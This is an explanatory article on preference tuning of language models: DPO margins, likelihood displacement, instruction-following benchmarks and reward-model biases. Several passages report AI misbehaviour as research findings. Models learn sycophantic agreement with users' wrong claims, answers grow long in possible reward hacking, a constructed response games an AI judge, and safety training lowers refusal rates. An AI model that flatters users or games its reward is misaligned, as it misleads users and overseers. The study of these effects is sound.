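Chittepu and colleagues simulated the annotations with UltraFeedback's scores and built the comparisons in two ways. Matching every pair with two pairs with weaker preferences ranked test pairs most accurately, even compared with using the true score gaps as targets. Drawing the comparisons at random gave lower accuracy but better generated answers. They explain that a model can gain accuracy by getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, which may make its answers worse.

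Random comparisons also change which pairs the model trains on. A pair with a strong preference is the stronger one in most of its comparisons, so the model often trains on it, while pairs with the weakest preferences are used almost only to set targets. The random version's advantage in generation could therefore come from the targets or from training more often on wide-margin pairs.

### Wider margins with less likely responses

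Training logs usually include the average implicit margin, which nearly always rises because a larger margin lowers the DPO loss. The following two hypothetical runs, both with β = 0.1, end with the same margin on the rink pair.

| | Log-probability, keyed answer | Log-probability, essay | Implicit rewards | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −300 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Run A | −15 | −325 | 0.5 and −2.5 | 3 |
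| Run B | −30 | −340 | −1.0 and −4.0 | 3 |

Both runs have a loss of 0.05 on this pair, but the keyed answer has become about 150 times more likely in run A and 22,000 times less likely in run B. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, run B must have made some other responses more likely, but we can't tell from the margin which ones.

In 2024, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and showed that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and filtering out those pairs reduced it.

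Another 2024 paper, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, explains how the two probabilities come to move together. If g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

chosen: ‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩

rejected: ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²

The inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ is large when the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. If ‖g_c‖² = 4, ‖g_r‖² = 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. The margin grows by 3 although both responses have become less likely. If we swap the two squared lengths, the changes are +4 and +1. The margin again grows by 3, but the rejected response also becomes more likely, which would matter if it were unsafe. Yuan and colleagues call this effect *gradient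 entanglement*.

A target margin doesn't fix the problem because it changes the pair's weight, σ(γ − z), but not the direction, g_c − g_r. For an entangled pair, a larger γ only makes the model take more steps in a direction that lowers both probabilities. The risk is greatest when the two responses share most of their text, as the two keyed answers with different locations do, so a rule that strengthens close pairs needs particular care.

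Still, a fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful. The effect depends on how far it falls and what the model writes instead. A prompt can have many good answers, and the probability may move to one that is as good or better. *ξ-DPO* shows training curves in which the chosen and rejected rewards both fall with AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO with adaptive targets, while the chosen reward rises with ξ-DPO. But AlphaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in one of the paper's four settings (58.7% against 57.5%) and was within about two points in the others. In the Mistral run by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, the chosen log-probability fell by 1,000 and the win rate dropped sharply.

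### A positive margin is not a correct ranking

Many logs also show the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. A positive margin means that the chosen response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. The model may still be more likely to write the rejected response.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −20. If training changes these to −55 and −25, the implicit margin is 1 when β = 0.1, and the pair counts as correct in the training log. But the rejected response is still far more likely under the policy. For the chosen response to become more likely, the implicit margin would have to exceed β × 40 = 4, where the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is below 0.02.

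In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often tuned models gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. They found that most leading models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets, and concluded that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

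Ranking accuracy also differs from the quality of what the model writes. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy tracked the win rate closely while the model was still near the reference model. In later results from Ru and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues, the two diverge, although these papers measure accuracy on the model's own margins in different ways.

### Why the DPO margin has no limit

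Azar, Guo and colleagues argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that DPO can overfit because it treats preference labels as certain. Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the chosen response appears to win 100% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a win probability of 1 requires an infinite reward margin, so DPO keeps widening the implicit margin.

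Raising β doesn't solve this in theory, because an infinite reward difference divided by a larger β is still infinite. The optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however strongly β penalizes drift from the reference model. In practice, the limited number of training steps, the learning rate and conflicting preference pairs keep the margin finite.

Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

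L = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the implicit margin before multiplication by β. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. Early in training, the keyed answer in the rink pair had gained 2 in log-probability and the essay had lost 3, so h was 5. IPO would stop increasing the implicit margin there, at 0.5. If the margin grew to 3, h would be 30, and IPO would push the margin back down toward 0.5.

An implicit margin of 0.5 is a small target. DPO would settle there if 38% of the labels were flipped at random. The small target may explain why IPO scored only 0.10 to 0.35 in Rho's film-review experiment, while DPO scored 1.48 to 1.71. Rho used β = 0.1 for both methods, which set IPO's target at 0.5 for every pair even though the true margins could be as large as 6.

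IPO has also had mixed results on larger models. Sun and colleagues found that its length-controlled win rate was 6 to 9 points below DPO's for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and 1.5 points above it for Mistral. One possible problem is that IPO's squared loss penalises margins for being too wide as well as too narrow. *ξ-DPO* provides some evidence for this, since its loss is also squared but nearly ignores margins above the target. Without that exception, training narrowed the widest margins and the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% the model scored before preference training. Training may therefore work better if it leaves margins above the target alone instead of narrowing them.

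Limiting the margin doesn't remove the need to stop training in time. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that over-optimisation, best known from reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, also affects methods without one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they trained models with DPO, IPO and a related method and tracked how far each drifted from its reference model. As the drift increased, quality tended to rise and then fall, often before the model had seen the whole dataset once. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the widest margin would usually pick the last one, even if an earlier one gave better answers.

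## Do the gains mean that instructions are followed better?

The gains do not always mean that the model follows instructions better. Most experiments on margins measure whether an AI judge prefers the trained model's answers. A model can win more of those comparisons while missing more of the user's constraints, as happened in one study that selected the pairs with the widest reward-model margins. Training on pairs that differ mainly in whether the response followed the instruction has produced more consistent gains.

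### Three outcomes

A higher score after preference tuning can mean that an AI judge prefers the new answers, that the answers meet more of the constraints a program can check, or that people get more of what they wanted. These outcomes often occur together, but one can occur without the others.

Suppose a model answers the ice-rink prompt with all three keys but gives the year as 1867 instead of 1876. IFEval's program passes the answer because it checks only the word limit, and an AI judge may miss the error and prefer this answer to the essay. The user still gets the wrong year. Another model might put correct facts under all three keys but add so much background that the answer runs to 500 words. A judge may well prefer the fuller answer, while the program fails it. Whether the user minds the length depends on why they set the limit.

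AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench measure the first outcome, and most studies of margins rely mainly on such tests. IFEval measures the second. The third is the hardest to measure, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows everything they wanted.

### Judges that favour their own students

An AI judge may favour a model because it was trained on the judge's own responses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned smaller "student" models on each model's responses. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

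Li and colleagues' score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. They do the same for Gemini's student and average the two results.

Across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the average score was between 16% and 28% whenever Gemini was one of the two judges, and close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case the score would not reflect any bias they share.

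The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so these figures don't carry over directly to DPO. But the same overlap is common in preference tuning. In the Nash optimization runs, GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, rated all of them and judged the final models. When Tsai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the rater instead, the gain in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. They could not tell how much of that difference came from less accurate ratings and how much from the judge's bias toward models trained on its own ratings.

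When researchers compare margins, a bias cancels out if it affects every run equally, but not if a stricter margin also makes the judge's own responses a larger share of the chosen ones, as happened to some extent in the margin sweep by Tsai and colleagues.

A model can also score high on these tests without giving good responses. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which one specially constructed response, repeated for every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. A high win rate is therefore evidence of one judge's preference, not of quality in general, although, as Tsai and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show that ordinary models exploit the test.

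Many of the comparisons also use only one training run per setting. AlpacaEval's standard errors don't include the variation between training runs with the same recipe, which could be larger than the one- or two-point differences between many selection rules.

### IFEval scores in the delta learning study

IFEval avoids the problem of biased judges because it checks answers with a program, for example by counting words. Its scores are still noisy. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer its own answers over a 3B model's, its IFEval score rose from 78.2 to 80.0. When they reversed the labels, the score also rose, to 78.6.

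If the model had improved only by learning the right preference, reversing the labels should have lowered the score. DPO training may raise the score slightly regardless of the labels, or the changes may be due to chance. On IFEval's 541 prompts, 0.4 points is about two prompts and 1.8 points about ten. The standard error of a single score near 80% is about 1.7 points. This test therefore gives very little evidence that training the 8B model to prefer the better model's answers taught it to follow instructions.

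The larger changes in the same study are more convincing. This table shows the Tülu model's results after training on pairs from different sources, next to the IFEval score of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFEval, writer of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.2 | 71.3 | |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
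| Llama 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 data | 32.8 | 80.4 | several models |

Training on the Qwen 3B pairs raised the IFEval score by 7.3 points, which is too much for the choice of prompts to explain. The tuned model also scored far above Qwen 3B, so it didn't improve at meeting constraints just by copying a model that was already good at it.

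The two weakest datasets rank in the same order on both tests, but the best dataset differs. The Qwen 3B pairs lead the Tülu 3 data by 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trail it by 1.8 on IFEval. Smaller gains on one test match gains on the other even less well. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the filtered UltraFeedback pairs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.7 to 22.4, while its IFEval score fell from 76.5 to 76.2. The same pairs raised the 8B model's IFEval score by 2.9 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.4. A gain of a few points from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that a model meets more constraints.

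These runs don't show whether a *wider* margin helps on IFEval, because the writers of both the chosen and rejected responses change from row to row. Djuhera and colleagues raised IFEval scores with a filter that didn't require wide margins.

### A higher win rate with more missed constraints

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models, and sampled two responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reward model, either Skywork or ArmoRM, scored both responses. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the widest score gap and trained Qwen on them with DPO.

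They compared this with their own method, which grades each response against a checklist of the prompt's requirements. They also ran the same grader, a 72B Qwen model, without the checklist. In the table, strict and loose are IFEval's two ways of scoring whole prompts. The FollowBench column shows the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint, and the InFoBench column shows the share of individual requirements it met.

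| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 36.2 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Widest Skywork margin | 41.5 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| Widest ArmoRM margin | 38.1 | 50.8 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 33.4 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
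| Checklist | 37.1 | 54.6 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 |

The model trained on the pairs with the widest Skywork margins had the best win rates on both judge-based tests, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have picked it. But training on those pairs also lowered strict IFEval accuracy by 4.5 points and the FollowBench score by 1.9.

However, the loose IFEval score rose slightly, so many of the new strict failures probably came from formatting marks or an extra first or last line. Such failures would matter to someone who asked for bare text to paste into another program, but perhaps not to someone reading the answer.

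The loss on FollowBench was more serious. Some of its prompts constrain the content of the answer, for example by requiring the model to consider inflation when it discusses interest rates. The model met the constraints in 60.0% of these prompts before training, 52.8% after training on the widest Skywork margins and 66.4% after training with checklists. But both reward models raised the InFoBench score by several points, so wide margins improved some kinds of instruction following and harmed others.

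None of the baselines uses a random 40% of the pairs, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the width of the margin and how much from the reward model's labels. One example in the paper suggests that a wide margin can be misleading. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the model wrote two acceptable sentences about a forest, and Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, Skywork gave 25.5 to a correct translation and 0.0 to gibberish in several languages. The two gaps are almost equal, so ranking pairs by margin treats them as almost equally useful, even though only the second pair contains a response that failed the instruction.

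### Scoring each requirement

The checklist method first samples responses of varying quality from four Qwen models. A 72B model then lists the ways a response to the prompt could fail, writes a yes-or-no question for each, and weights each question from 0 to 100. For the rink prompt, the questions might be whether the answer uses the three keys, whether it stays under 487 words, and whether the location is specific.

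The 72B model grades a response on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such grades to reduce noise. Where a program can check the requirement exactly, they average its verdict with the model's grade. If s_k is a response's score on item k and w_k is the item's weight, the total is

score(y) = Σ w_k s_k(y) / Σ w_k

The response with the higher total becomes the chosen one. The method doesn't select pairs by the difference in totals, though. It keeps the 40% with the largest difference on any single item:

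gap = max_k |s_k(y₁) − s_k(y₂)|

This rule can keep pairs that a filter on the total would drop. Take the two keyed answers that give the location as "London, England" and as "England", and suppose the checklist has four items of equal weight. Both answers score 95 on three of the items, but they score 90 and 10 on whether the location is specific. Their totals differ by only 20, while the gap on that item is 80. Another pair might score 85 and 60 on every item, a difference of 25 both in total and on each item. A filter on the total would prefer that second pair, and the checklist rule prefers the first, where the label points to one clear mistake. (The rule has a flaw, at least in principle. The chosen response can be the one that failed the item with the largest gap, if it did better on the others.)

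Training with checklists raised the starting model's score on every test in the table, though strict IFEval accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The researchers warn that their models' IFEval scores vary from run to run, so the FollowBench and InFoBench gains are better evidence. The same 72B grader did worse on every test without a checklist, so its size can't explain those gains. The quality of the checklist also mattered, since the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3 when the 72B model wrote the questions from the prompt alone, without sample responses.

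The reward models predict preferences better than checklists do. On the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, Skywork picked the preferred response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist scores. A reward model can therefore rank answers well and still be poor at identifying which pairs will teach a model to meet constraints.

Grading the pairs with checklists took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. The method also scored lower on FollowBench than supervised fine-tuning, 51.7% to 55.8%, when the researchers started from the base version of Qwen, which had no instruction tuning.

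### Correcting a failed response

Checklists help a developer find pairs of responses that differ on a requirement, but the two may also differ in many other ways. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes most of those other differences by correcting a failed response instead of sampling a new one.

Cheng and colleagues use two copies of a model. The first, the actor, writes several responses to a prompt. The second, the refiner, judges several times whether each response follows the instruction and takes the majority verdict. When a response fails, the refiner writes several revised versions and keeps revising them until one passes. The successful revision becomes the chosen response, and the original failed response becomes the rejected one. They train the actor on these pairs with DPO, train the refiner on its successful judgments and revisions, and repeat the process for three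 rounds.

Two small experiments show why irrelevant differences matter. In one, models had to write a given letter a given number of times, such as twelve. The rejected response always had the wrong number of letters, in lower case. The chosen response had the right number, in lower case for one model and in capitals for the other. The model trained on capitals quickly learned to write capitals, but it learned to count less well than the model trained on lower case.

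In the other experiment, the task was to write a story with a specified first and last sentence. The rejected story lacked one of the two sentences. Training made the model better at the task when the chosen response was the same story with the missing sentence added, but worse when the chosen response was a different story. Both kinds of chosen story followed the instruction, so a program that checks for the two sentences would have given both kinds of pair the same margin.

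The full method also worked on ordinary prompts. The IFEval figures here average its strict and loose scores.

| Llama-3-8B | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| After three rounds of SPaR | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Self-rewarding, independent samples | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Meta-rewarding, independent samples | 79.9 | 67.3 |

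More than half of the FollowBench gain came from the first step, in which Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's responses. Nearly all of the IFEval gain came from the rounds of preference training. The methods in the last two rows, in which the model judges its own independently sampled answers, both gained less. Removing the refined pairs from SPaR lowered strict prompt-level IFEval accuracy by 2.6 points and the FollowBench score by 3.1.

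SPaR's pairs are more alike than independent samples (text similarity of 0.90 versus 0.85). Very similar pairs risk likelihood displacement, but the gains suggest they are still worth using when the remaining difference is what the user cares about.

### Pairs in which each response meets different constraints

A prompt with many constraints raises another problem, because two responses may each meet some that the other misses. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six constraints, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. A developer who counts the constraints met would choose the first, four to three, but training on that pair would also push the model away from meeting E and F.

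Sampling until a response meets every constraint takes a lot of compute. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of its responses will meet all six, and 11% will meet all ten in a longer prompt.

Huang, Lin and colleagues change the prompt instead. They reverse the constraints that the chosen response missed, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". With E and F reversed, the first response meets all six constraints and the second meets only D. This widens the gap from one constraint to five without changing either response. For the rink prompt, reversing the demand for three keys would make the essay a correct answer.

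They also add a target margin of 0.05 to the DPO loss for each constraint on which the responses differ, so the target in the example is 0.25.

The table shows results on SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to its system prompt over five turns of conversation, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns.

| Model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, reversed constraints | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, reversed constraints |
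|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

The new method did better in all eight comparisons, but the target margin probably explains little of the improvement. At the start of training, the margin raises the weight of a pair with five differences only from 0.50 to 0.56. Reversing the constraints changes much more, because it removes the part of the training signal that teaches the model to break them.

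Ordinary DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's SysBench score by more than ten points but barely changed its Multi-IF score, which went from 66.6 to 66.7. The training data, like SysBench, consisted of system prompts with constraints. So even a large gain on one test of instruction following may not carry over to another.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) also uses the stricter standard for chosen responses, counting a response as positive only if it passes every check. A language model writes a separate program to check each constraint, and each program must pass more than 80% of six test cases. The standard removes pairs in which the chosen response breaks a constraint, but it depends on programs that a model wrote and tested against its own examples.

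### Constraints that programs cannot check

Programs can check only some of what people ask for. *VerIF* (2025) describes a training set of 22,000 prompts in which length limits and keywords make up 22.3% of the constraints. The other 77.7% concern format, content and style, which are often hard to verify with code. A model could improve on IFEval without getting better at following these constraints.

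Researchers usually use AI judges to check such constraints, so it again matters what the judge rewards. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) offers a way to test this. Human annotators decide whether each response meets each constraint, and the benchmark builds its pairs from their decisions. The annotators also remove pairs whose responses differ greatly in style or format, and pairs in which the rejected response is better written. A developer could run a reward model on pairs like these before using its margins to select training data. If the model gives them narrow or negative margins, a filter for wide margins would discard many of the comparisons that teach instruction following.

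Evidence about what users wanted is much scarcer. The win rates in the margin experiments come from AI judges or reward models, and Tsai and colleagues list the lack of a human-preference study among their limitations. Even human annotators would be judging responses to prompts that other people wrote. A better study would ask people to bring their own requests and compare answers from a model trained on wide margins and one trained on moderate margins, without knowing which was which. They could then say which answer they would use and what it had missed.

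## What does the model learn when the margin does not track what the user wants?

The model learns any difference that consistently separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the user cares about it. Selecting pairs with wide margins helps against random scoring errors, because those vary from pair to pair. It does not help if the reward model always overrates a feature such as length, and it can make that bias easier to learn.

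### Random errors and consistent ones

We can write a measured margin M as the true difference in quality, D, plus an error, E:

M = D + E

Suppose that D and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any measured margin is then real, so a margin of 4 has an expected true difference of 2. The label on such a pair is still almost certain to be right. The true difference varies around 2 with a variance of only 1/2, and in general the chance that it is positive is

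P(D > 0 | M = m) = Φ(m/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 76% at a margin of 1, 92% at 2 and 99.8% at 4.

If the reward model's errors are random, the half of the margin that comes from them does little harm. The reward model may have overrated a joke in one pair and missed a wrong date in another. Those errors push the model being trained in unrelated directions and largely cancel out over thousands of pairs.

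Now suppose the error is the difference in length between the two responses, measured in standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, the chosen response at a margin of 4 is on average two standard deviations longer than the rejected one. It is longer in 99.8% of such pairs, compared with 76% at a margin of 1. Filtering for wide margins therefore makes length predict the label as reliably as quality does. The model can lower its DPO loss by learning to favor either one, so it will tend to learn both.

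Whether longer answers harm the user depends on the prompt. The answer to the ice-rink question has to stay under 487 words, and a model that has learned to write longer answers will break such limits more often, even if its answers have become more accurate.

The real share of the margin also depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the standard deviation of its error is twice that of the true difference, only a fifth of the margin is real, and the label on a pair with a margin of 4 is right 81% of the time.

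### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and a wide margin can be weaker evidence of what the user wants than a moderate one.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality plus an independent error, and prove what happens when responses are selected for ever higher measured reward. If the error has light enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected responses keeps rising. If the error's tails are much heavier than those of true quality, expected quality eventually falls back to the average for all responses. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

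The same mathematics applies to margins. The table below compares normal errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example. The true difference is still normally distributed in both cases.

| Measured margin | True difference, normal error | Label right, normal error | True difference, heavy-tailed error | Label right, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 0.45 | 74% |
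| 2 | 1.0 | 92% | 0.72 | 78% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 0.57 | 70% |
| 10 | 5.0 | over 99.9% | 0.20 | 58% |

With heavy-tailed errors, a margin of 2 is the most reliable in the table, and a margin of 10 identifies the better response only slightly more often than chance. This is because errors as large as 10 sometimes occur, while true differences that large almost never do. The pair about Zulu soldiers, in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, may be an example of such an error.

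Heavy tails could therefore explain why moderate margins sometimes beat the widest ones, but the available evidence suggests that reward models don't have tails this heavy. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 short responses from a 7B Llama chat model and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, with a somewhat longer tail on the low side. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. The highest scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce it.

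These tests covered few reward models, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. But Xiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest light-tailed errors. Using the highest-scoring of 400 responses as the chosen response worked about as well as using a response that scored two standard deviations above the mean. If the top scores had been mostly error, it should have worked much worse.

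The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. For example, longer answers are often better up to a point, but a reward model may keep adding reward for length after quality stops rising.

### Three headings against two

A small experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far one consistent difference between responses can change a model's behavior. They used the number of bold section headings as the only measure of quality, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with known numbers of headings, and then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

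| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer responses with three sections over those with two raised its average to 81.1 sections per response, and it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the same three-section responses lowered the average. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the difference between the two responses.

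Geng and colleagues offer the result as evidence that a model can learn from examples weaker than its own answers, but it is equally good evidence that an unwanted habit can grow far beyond anything in the data. To lower the DPO loss, the model only has to make the three-section response more likely relative to the two-section one. A general preference for headings achieves that, and no pair marks four headings as too many.

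The difference in each pair was a single heading, so a small difference isn't necessarily safe. It mattered here because it went in the same direction in every pair. In ordinary data, the chosen response has more headings in some pairs and fewer in others, so the effect should be much weaker. However, if a developer selects pairs with a reward model that overrates headings, the chosen response will have more headings in a larger share of pairs.

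### What reward models overrate

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models to find out which consistent errors they make. Four are close to the state of the art, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, or a verbose one, averaging 477. A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The older model picked it much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did the opposite and more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and appear to have overcorrected. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of a reward model's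 length bias and can't assume that it favours long answers.

Another common bias is toward answers that agree with the user. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues took questions it had gotten right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B, the best model on this test, did about 35 points better than AllenAI-Llama-8B, the worst of the newer models.

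A user might ask when the first artificial ice rink opened and add, "I think it was 1867." A reward model biased toward agreeing with users may score an answer of 1867 above the correct answer, 1876. If it does, the wrong answer becomes the chosen response, and DPO trains the model to repeat the user's mistake.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the rewards for replies that endorse a user's misconception and replies that correct it. The researchers generated 64 replies of each kind for every prompt and scored them with public reward models. For a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The model was instructed to agree or to correct, so it might agree less often when answering freely. But if a developer samples many responses and takes the highest-scoring one, a few agreeing replies could be enough for one of them to be selected.

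Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers, the accuracy of the five models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedge would have told the user that the answer was uncertain.

The last bias concerns writing style. Fein and colleagues correlated a response's reward with whether the response was more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This bias matters most for size-based pairs, because one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

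### Growing answers in Nash optimization

The Nash optimization runs by Tsai and colleagues show how repeated preference training can affect answer length. The table gives the average number of characters per answer when GPT-4o rated the answers.

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |

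Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Its length-controlled win rate also rose, from 6.8% to 18.4%, which suggests that the judge's preference did not come from length alone. However, Tsai and colleagues had not checked that the statistical adjustment for length works for answers this long. They caution that longer answers do not by themselves demonstrate reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better, although reward hacking would produce the same pattern. Comparing answers of equal length would help determine whether reward hacking occurred.

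Mistral's answers may have grown longer early on partly because it learned to write like GPT-4o, which supplied some of the responses. On the first round's training prompts, GPT-4o's answers averaged 1,148 characters and Mistral's 806. By the second round, Mistral's averaged 2,049 characters and GPT-4o's 1,253. Mistral's answers kept growing after that, so copying GPT-4o's length can't explain the later growth. The rating guide mentioned conciseness, but the method did not explicitly control length.

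Llama's typical answer grew less than the averages suggest. After three rounds, its median answer was 2,796 characters long, and about 5% of its answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit. Some of the growth in the average may therefore come from a small number of answers that failed to stop.

When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum rating margin from 1 to 5, average answer length fell from 2,978 to 2,542 characters. If GPT-4o's ratings had strongly favoured length, stricter selection should have made the answers longer. But the stricter settings also gave the model far fewer pairs to train on, and slightly more of the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, whose answers were usually shorter. Either change could have hidden an effect of the margin on length.

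The starting point mattered too. When Tsai and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on highly rated responses, its answers averaged only 2,030 characters after three rounds, and its length-controlled win rate was also lower, at 12.6%.

### When reward sources disagree

If two reward models give very different margins to the same pair, at least one margin is wrong or the models are measuring different things. Deng and colleagues found a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins on all four datasets they plotted. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had widely varying explicit margins, some of them strongly negative.

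In the simple model above, two sources with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.5. A much weaker correlation means either that at least one source has errors larger than the true differences, or that the two sources reflect different preferences.

Deng and colleagues also examined pairs of newly sampled responses chosen for having the widest margin under one strong reward model. Some of these preferences were ambiguous under a second reward model with similar accuracy on a public benchmark. We should expect some of this disagreement, because picking the widest pair from many noisy scores favours responses that the first model happened to score inaccurately. With independent errors of the size assumed above, a pair with a margin of 4 from the first model would have an expected margin of 2 from the second, and the second would reverse the label about 5% of the time.

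Agreement between reward models is harder to interpret, because two models that both overrate long answers will give similar margins to a pair whose responses differ mainly in length. Deng and colleagues found that the implicit margins of their 1B and 3B models were strongly correlated. Both models may judge quality well, or they may have learned the same errors from similar data.

### Over-optimisation

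Researchers studied the dangers of an imperfect reward in reinforcement learning before they turned to preference pairs. Kwa and colleagues credit the concept of over-optimisation to a 2023 paper by Leo Gao and colleagues. That paper found that when training on an imperfect reward moves a model too far from its starting point, its performance on the true objective starts to fall. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall in performance with DPO.

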